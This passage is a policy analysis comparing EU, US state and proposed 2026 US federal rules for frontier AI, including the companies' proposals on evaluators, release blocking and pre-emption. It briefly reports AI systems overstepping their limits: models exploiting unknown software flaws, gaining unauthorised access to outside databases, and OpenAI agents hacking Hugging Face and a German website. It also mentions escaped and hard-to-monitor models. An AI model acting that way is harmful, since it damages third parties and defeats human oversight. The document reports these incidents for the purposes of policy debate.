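The European Union's AI Act of 2024 similarly requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act presumes such risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models had passed the American threshold and about 15 more lay between the two, so the European threshold covered roughly six times as many. Developers rarely publish how much computing they use for training, and outside estimates may omit some of the computing that the laws count.

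The four duties are broadly worded, so the EU's AI Office organised a voluntary Code of Practice to explain how to meet them. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics, wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, governments and campaign groups could comment on the drafts. The developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which campaigners criticised as privileged access. The developers therefore had more of the drafters' time than most participants, though they did not write the text themselves, unlike the companies on the FAA's drone committee.

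The text changed under pressure from several sides. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess, and the third made assessing it optional. The final code requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, including threats to fundamental rights.

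The sharpest argument was over outside evaluation. Companies objected that the Act itself did not require it. Bengio replied that they should not "grade their own homework". The final code requires independent evaluators unless a developer's model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or the developer can't find qualified experts. The second exception may be hard to avoid in a field with few experts, and it gives developers little reason to help train more.

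The Act already allows a developer to sell a model whether or not it signs the code. Signing gives the developer an accepted way to show that it complies, with less paperwork and more certainty about what the regulator expects. A developer that refuses has to prove compliance by other means and can expect more questions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed, though Google warned that the rules could slow AI in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

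The developers accepted outside evaluation in Europe after most of them had resisted it in California, which suggests that the default prohibition is not the only way to make firms accept demanding terms. European lawmakers had already imposed the duties and attached heavy fines, so the developers would have faced both even if they had refused the code. In California, they could still hope to avoid a law altogether, and in 2024 they did.

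### The standards committees and the enforcement dates

The code is meant to serve until Europe has formal technical standards. A joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing the standards for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment software. A product that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory found that companies and consultancies supplied more than half of the committee's members. Small charities can rarely spare someone for years of technical meetings.

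The committee has also influenced the timetable. The European Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, but they were late. That November the Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, which were due in August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to new dates of December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. There is no evidence that companies delayed the standards on purpose, but firms that can sell without the standards lose nothing when the committee is slow.

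The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

### The four questions applied

No text in this group makes a developer wait for approval, so a slow regulator delays nothing. The answers to the other questions vary.

| Text | An outcome the model can fail? | Who measures? | Who can refuse permission? | If the developer falls short? |
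|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | "Unreasonable risk", without a number | Developer, with a yearly audit of compliance | Nobody beforehand; a court could order a halt | Up to 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent, after harm or imminent danger |
| RAISE as passed | "Unreasonable risk", without a number | Developer | Nobody beforehand; a court could order a halt | Up to $10 million, then $30 million |
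| SB 53 | Only the developer's own thresholds | Developer | Nobody | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE as amended | Only the developer's own thresholds | Developer | Nobody | Up to $3 million for a repeated violation |
| SB 315 | Only the developer's own thresholds | Developer, with an independent audit | Nobody | Up to $3 million for a repeated violation |
| EU Act and code | Risk the developer judges unacceptable by its own criteria | Developer, usually with outside evaluators | Nobody beforehand; the Commission can order a recall | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

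SB 1047 and the first version of RAISE came closest to a rigorous rule. A model could have failed to meet their requirements, though only a lawsuit would have settled whether it had. The three state laws now on the books are procedural. The European code is also procedural in most of its detail, but it is backed by a regulator that can take a model off the market.

A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue that spends $1 billion on computation for one model could have been fined up to $100 million for a first violation under SB 1047, and the European maximum would be $300 million. Under SB 53, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.01 percent of the developer's revenue. That is small enough to become the routine expense that the AI Now Institute warned about, although fines for several violations could add up and the publicity might hurt more than the fine.

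### Holding a firm to its own plan

The main objection to these laws concerns enforcement. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California can punish a developer for breaking its own commitments but has no systematic way to check whether it keeps them, so the state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom, who signed the law, said that it "does a little, not enough".

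An audit like the one in Illinois would help check whether a developer follows its plan, but it can't strengthen a weak plan. A developer that delivers nine of ten promised safeguards breaks the law, even though it does more than a developer that complies by promising and delivering three. The law thus gives companies a reason to promise less. SB 53 also gives a developer that materially changes its framework 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could loosen a safeguard and release a model before the public learns of the change. In April 2025, OpenAI had already reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

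The developer's wording also matters. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and conceded that its wording was ambiguous. A regulator could have clarified the requirement if it had written it, but OpenAI had written the requirement it was accused of breaking.

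In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws. CSIS considers this restriction consistent with a voluntary pledge that developers made in Seoul in 2024. Because no authority could have compelled it, as CSIS notes, another company might have released the same model to everyone.

### The case for starting with procedure

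Defenders of the laws reply that legislators don't yet know enough to write better ones. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. For example, if legislators had required developers to pass a particular hacking test in 2024, newer models would probably have made it irrelevant within a year or two.

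*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment, describes an evidence dilemma for governments. Acting early may entrench bad policies, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. On this view, the law mainly produces information that later rules can use. Two contributors to the guide have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and another now works for the California agency that receives the incident reports, so they know the subject well but some have a stake in it.

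The argument depends on whether the government receives useful information. Ziosi and colleagues report that models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Many such incidents would fall outside SB 53's reporting duty because nobody died or was injured. The guide urges California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to decide how detailed a framework must be. California's first annual summary of incidents is not due until January 2027, when New York's law takes effect, so there is little public evidence yet on how well the state laws work.

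Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law's yearly updates and regular reports as a continuous feedback loop, in contrast to a single check before release. This is an advantage for a product that its developer keeps changing after release. Regulators can also do both, as the FDA does when it approves a drug and then monitors its side effects.

Even a law that copies existing practice can improve on voluntary promises. Under SB 53, a company can no longer quietly abandon its framework or misdescribe its safety work without legal risk. The law may be lenient for the most careful companies but somewhat demanding for those that lag behind. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. A duty to publish their assessments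 might push the other four to test properly, to avoid an embarrassing summary.

The remaining argument for procedural laws is that later legislators can build on them. Illinois did so when it took California's template and added the audit that California had dropped. In December 2026, two of SB 53's three sponsors backed a new California bill, *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. New York's new office can add requirements without returning to the legislature. But a template can also weaken a stricter law. New York's legislature had already passed a ban on releasing dangerous models, and it gave up the ban to match California.

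## AI rules since the US government began to restrict releases in 2026

None of the American state laws lets an official block a model's release. But in June 2026 a federal directive, issued without any new statute, led a developer to take two models off the market. Developers and legislators have since disagreed about how much power the government should have to stop a model, and what it should have to prove first.

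### From a voluntary review to a deadline for auditors

Attitudes in Washington changed after Anthropic announced Mythos in April and kept it from general release. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the White House had spent months before that dismissing national security risks from AI and had mainly tried to override state safety laws. In May, news reports described plans for a mandatory government review before release. The executive order that followed at the start of June instead created a voluntary review and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

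On 12 June the government issued an export directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, so they contain no general test of whether a model is safe. The government later lifted the directive. OpenAI, meanwhile, gave its GPT-5.6 model only a limited release.

In September the White House reached an accord with developers. By 9 October it had announced a Super Intelligence Force led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

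| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos and restricts access to it |
| May | News reports describe mandatory review before release |
| Start of June | Executive order creates a voluntary review |
| 2 June | OpenAI publishes a blueprint for a federal law |
| 4 June | Two members of Congress release the draft Great American AI Act |
| 10 June | Anthropic publishes its framework |
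| 12 June | Export directive leads Anthropic to withdraw two models |
| 23 July | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act |
| September | White House accord with developers |
| 16 October | *Politico* publishes a draft bill that Anthropic had given to lawmakers |
| 19 November | House members release an outline of the SAFE AI Act |
| 3 December | Senator Adam Schiff announces the MONITOR Act |
| 31 December | Deadline for developers to hire outside auditors |

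### A voluntary scheme or licensing in practice?

The government says that developers take part in a voluntary review and that nobody needs a licence. But Hashim and colleagues, who write for the AI policy publication Transformer, describe Schiff's bill, which would require every advanced model to be approved before release, as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach".

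The government is right that a developer can decline a review under the June order without breaking any rule. But since 12 June every developer has known that the government can get a model withdrawn by other means, and there is no published standard for avoiding this. The review is therefore harder to decline than the word "voluntary" suggests.

The limited release of GPT-5.6 is weaker evidence of licensing, because a company may hold a model back for its own reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Other evidence counts against the licensing description. The directive was temporary, and whatever review took place did not prevent OpenAI from launching GPT-6 Astra in early September. That model was much harder to monitor than its predecessors and had left some employees "deeply concerned" (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*).

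American developers therefore seem to have default permission, subject to a veto that they can't predict. This changes what a firm wants from a rule. The invented firm in the earlier example earned $10 million a month and opposed every rule when its sales were already legal. Suppose there is now a one-in-five chance each year that the government halts its sales for six months. The expected loss is $12 million a year, or $60 million over five years. If a rule immediately removed this risk, the firm would be $20 million better off with a rigorous version that cost $40 million, and $55 million better off with a procedural version that cost $5 million. But if the rigorous rule removed only half the risk, it would save the firm $30 million, less than it cost, and the firm would oppose it again. Such a firm has a strong interest in any clause that takes away the government's other ways of stopping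 it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed in June

OpenAI's blueprint starts from what the company calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the common core of the California, New York and Illinois laws, then override state laws on the same risks. The blueprint's main addition to the state laws is a compulsory evaluation of only the most capable models by CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. The requirement would begin once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reprints the blueprint with comments on each provision.

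Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) relies more on private evaluators but would let the government stop a release. Within six months of the law's enactment, each large developer would have to engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report, question its staff and publish a review. Developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.

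| Question | OpenAI, 2 June | Anthropic, 10 June |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | The developer, then CAISI before release; private auditors check compliance every year | The developer, with at least one independent evaluator; perhaps a government agency later |
| Who can block a release? | Nobody | A government agency, possibly only through a court, for listed violations |
| What if the review is late? | The developer can release the model without penalty | A missing evaluation is a violation, which can stop further releases |
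| Who writes the measurements? | CAISI, working with developers and others | The developer describes its own; the evaluator criticises them |
| What happens to state laws? | Congress overrides those on the same frontier risks | Congress overrides them only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework |
| What about liability? | No blanket safe harbours | Compliance gives no immunity under state law |

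#### Blocking a release

CAISI's job under OpenAI's blueprint would be to evaluate models and recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments." A developer could release a model against CAISI's advice if it published the findings and its response. Khan, a researcher at the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that the evaluation is closer to advisory than mandatory, but sees a legitimate reason to avoid putting a single government censor between a company and the public. Bad publicity and the threat of a lawsuit may be enough to deter most harms, but they are a poor safeguard against a catastrophe because a court can award damages only afterwards.

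The blueprint would also let a developer release a model if CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff, hardware or time. The 1938 drug law had a similar default. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If each submitted three models a year and CAISI could evaluate only ten, five of the 15 could be released without a finished evaluation. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead.

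Anthropic's framework lists four violations that would allow an agency to act:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

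The agency could then seek fines or a ban on further releases until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could require the developer to restrict a model already in use.

Anthropic presents these powers as options, alongside several possible limits on them. One limit would require the agency to go to court, with temporary orders available in emergencies. Another would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. Then, if a developer and its evaluator both judged a model acceptable, an agency that disagreed could only try to show that the evaluator was unqualified, was rushed or had a conflict of interest.

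Khan likens Anthropic's scheme to the FAA's, but its timing is also looser. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of airliner until the FAA has certified the design. Under Anthropic's framework, an evaluator would review the developer's latest risk report, which might come out only every six months. The framework does not require that review before each release, so a dangerous model could be on sale for months before an outsider published an opinion of it.

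#### Writing the measurements

Much of OpenAI's blueprint concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. There is no agreed way to measure this. Under the blueprint, CAISI would develop measurements with developers, academics and security agencies, using data that the developers supply. Khan regards this arrangement as the companies' most lasting source of influence, because whoever defines the measurement largely decides what counts as dangerous. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but wants CAISI to publish its methods, have independent experts validate them and keep the final say over the text.

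OpenAI's yearly audit would not solve this problem. The auditor would check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, much as Illinois requires, and the developer would choose and pay the auditor. Anthropic's evaluator would do more, including judging whether the developer had redacted too much. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may shop for a lenient evaluator. It suggests government ratings, shared funding and random assignment as remedies, but leaves all three optional.

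Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic proposed a maximum level of risk. OpenAI's blueprint uses "severe risk" without defining it, and Anthropic's proposal refers to "significant" risk without giving a number. A model could fail under Anthropic's proposal, but whether it did would depend on someone's judgement.

#### State laws and liability

Congress can pre-empt a state law in a day, but CAISI may need years to develop its tests and a supply of qualified auditors. Khan warns that the country could be left with neither working state laws nor a working federal system. As a precedent, Khan cites a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks, which four years later still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. Anthropic's condition that federal law must be at least as strong as its framework before state laws are pre-empted partly addresses this danger. It would offer more protection if it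 also required the federal system to already be running.

Both companies rejected a blanket safe harbour, which would protect a firm from lawsuits as long as it complied with the rules. Neither set a standard of care. Under OpenAI's version, a court might still treat compliance as evidence that the developer had been careful enough.

Some of the June proposals were stricter than California's SB 53. Both companies would require developers to report stolen or exposed model weights even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic would also require a yearly certificate of compliance and protect contractors who report dangers, a protection that California's legislature had dropped. A careful developer could meet these duties with little effort, but they go beyond the weakest existing law.

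### Anthropic's draft bill after the directive

Anthropic later turned its framework into a draft bill and gave it to a few congressional offices. The text that *Politico* published in October would have made it harder to stop a model than several of the June options would have. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk. The risk had to exceed SB 53's thresholds of $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured, and it had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

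The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that judges would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, objected that the draft did not tell judges to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The word "imminent" might also exclude a model that helped someone build a weapon over two years.

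Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify their own qualifications, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price. The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It gave the department no power to set standards for evaluators or models, so only Congress could have made the rules stricter.

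Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on security, escaped models and automated research. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who described the draft as a translation of the June framework that did not contain everything the company wanted. Cimino conceded that the wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

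The June framework and the October draft allow a rare comparison of one company's requests before and after the government made it withdraw products. The court route was one option among several in June, but the October draft made it the only route and barred any other official from suspending a model. This change matches the prediction from the example of the unpredictable veto, and Hashim likewise attributes the draft to a company trying to protect itself from a "capricious executive branch".

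The directive can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had already suggested in June that an agency should have to go to court rather than act on its own view of risk. The directive may still have affected which options the company chose. The public also has an interest in preventing a government from using safety powers to punish a company it dislikes, but a court could provide that protection while still weighing the danger of leaving a model on sale.

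### From the Great American AI Act to stricter bills

The first major bipartisan proposal of the summer was the draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have given CAISI permanent legal status and required developers to be audited by private bodies licensed by CAISI. A developer that failed to report a hazard that an auditor found would have paid $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that federal model testing would have been voluntary, so OpenAI's blueprint was stricter than the draft on this point.

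The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper thought this could cover all three state laws on frontier AI. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its pre-emption of state laws would make it do more harm than good. The technology trade group NetChoice objected to the audits, which it said could expose trade secrets.

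Obernolte and Trahan responded with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would set federal standards for evaluators and let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, it would override state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but generally leave states free to regulate how people use AI.

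By early December, three stricter proposals were under consideration. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee evaluations and the government could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests? | Who can stop a model? | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Licensed private auditors; voluntary federal testing | Fines for violations | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
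| FRONTIER Act, July | Private evaluators who meet federal standards | Government can suspend development or deployment | Overrides laws on audits, incidents and disclosure |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Government can block a model | Stronger laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary can block a model | Stronger laws survive |
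| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval | Stronger laws survive |

Schiff's MONITOR Act would prohibit deployment by default instead of permitting it. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding safety standards.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would require models to meet government safety standards, and officials would test them before a company used them, even internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer increased its models' capabilities and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

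By the four questions, this comes closest to a rigorous rule, because a product could fail a government test and a named official could keep it off the market. Its rigor would depend on standards that nobody has written yet. Most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

SAFE AI's sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, present it as a break with company-written rules. "No industry gets to police itself," Representative Sara Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). In September a coalition of advocacy groups had made the same case to the Senate in a letter, published by ARI (2026), calling for mandatory government standards and independent audits. The coalition described developers' recent voluntary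 commitments as progress, but pointed out that they go only as far as the companies allow.

Another bill, introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems capable of catastrophic harm (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). Senate negotiators have discussed a duty of care for developers and a power to block unsafe models, along with pre-emption of state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

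Congress had passed none of these proposals by 4 December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. SAFE AI was still a discussion draft in early December, and Schiff announced MONITOR on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte had not signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control.

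### Did the threat of restrictions produce the companies' proposals?

The export directive did not prompt either June proposal. OpenAI published its blueprint ten days before the directive, and Anthropic published its framework two days before it. The May reports of mandatory review may have prompted the proposals, and so may the executive order, which OpenAI's blueprint calls "an important step forward". Both companies may also have started drafting before the reports and the order.

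The companies were interested in rules before the threat, though. CSIS notes that OpenAI publicly advocated licences for powerful models around the time of the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, and Anthropic published a model law in 2025. At most, the threat changed the terms they asked for. OpenAI's terms became weaker on this point. It supported licensing when no licence was in prospect, then proposed an evaluator without a veto once compulsory review seemed likely. One explanation is that a company risks little by supporting a distant rule. Another is that OpenAI learned something in those three years about how governments use such powers, but it does not make that argument in its blueprint.

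New capabilities are a serious rival explanation for the companies' proposals. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that Mythos found thousands of severe software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, and argues that transparency alone is no longer enough. If Mythos alarmed both officials and developers, the proposals would have followed the reports of mandatory review without being caused by them. This would explain why OpenAI and Anthropic both now want outside evaluation of hacking abilities, but not why OpenAI wanted late reviews to expire or why Anthropic wanted to keep agencies from acting on their own judgement.

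State laws clearly influenced OpenAI, because its blueprint names all three that had passed their legislatures by June and asks Congress to replace them. A single federal law would have appealed to OpenAI even without a threat to releases. State laws explain less about Anthropic's June framework, which would have left them in place unless Congress passed a law at least as strong.

Public opinion fits the timing of the later bills better. Over the summer, people learned that OpenAI agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face and, in a separate incident, a German website. The sponsors of the shutdown bill cited the Hugging Face attack, and Jacobs referred to models that "hack other companies' systems". Demand for government-set standards grew after these incidents and came mainly from legislators and advocacy groups.

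These causes overlapped too closely for dates alone to separate them, but the content of the texts is more informative. The threat of restrictions best explains the clauses on deadlines, courts and agency discretion, and the other causes explain much of the rest.

### Would these rules entrench the leading developers?

Critics suspect that large developers want rules that smaller competitors can't afford. Khan describes OpenAI's audits and evaluations as a potential tollbooth for start-ups entering the frontier. Salop and Scheffman's theory supports this suspicion, because the same compliance cost would burden a small developer more than a large one.

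OpenAI replies that the rules should cover only the most capable systems and should not lock "today's industry structure into law". Khan points out that the blueprint sets no threshold and doesn't specify who would pay. Anthropic's more specific framework applies only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The July FRONTIER Act had a computing threshold ten times higher, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

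Anthropic's financial thresholds are good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, because they exempt the small rivals that a dominant firm would supposedly want to burden. But the exemption leaves a gap in safety, since a small company with a dangerous model would escape the rules. The leading companies would also keep a subtler advantage if CAISI builds its tests around their methods, because a newcomer that grows past the threshold would have to adopt those methods or persuade CAISI to accept its own.

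Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can't see what happens to their models after download, so Khan thinks OpenAI's incident-reporting duty would in effect exempt them. This exemption would help some of the leading developers' competitors, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to exclude competitors.

In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

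In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, had already signed a joint statement, Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides.

American courts generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government for a law, but not competitors who privately agree to restrict what they sell. A federal rule would therefore let AI companies slow down together with much less legal risk, which gives them another reason to want one. A slowdown could save them the expense of racing each other and leave their customers worse off, but people who sincerely feared the technology would also ask for one. Under the SAFE AI draft, CAISI would set the pace, so the companies could not simply choose whatever limit suited them.
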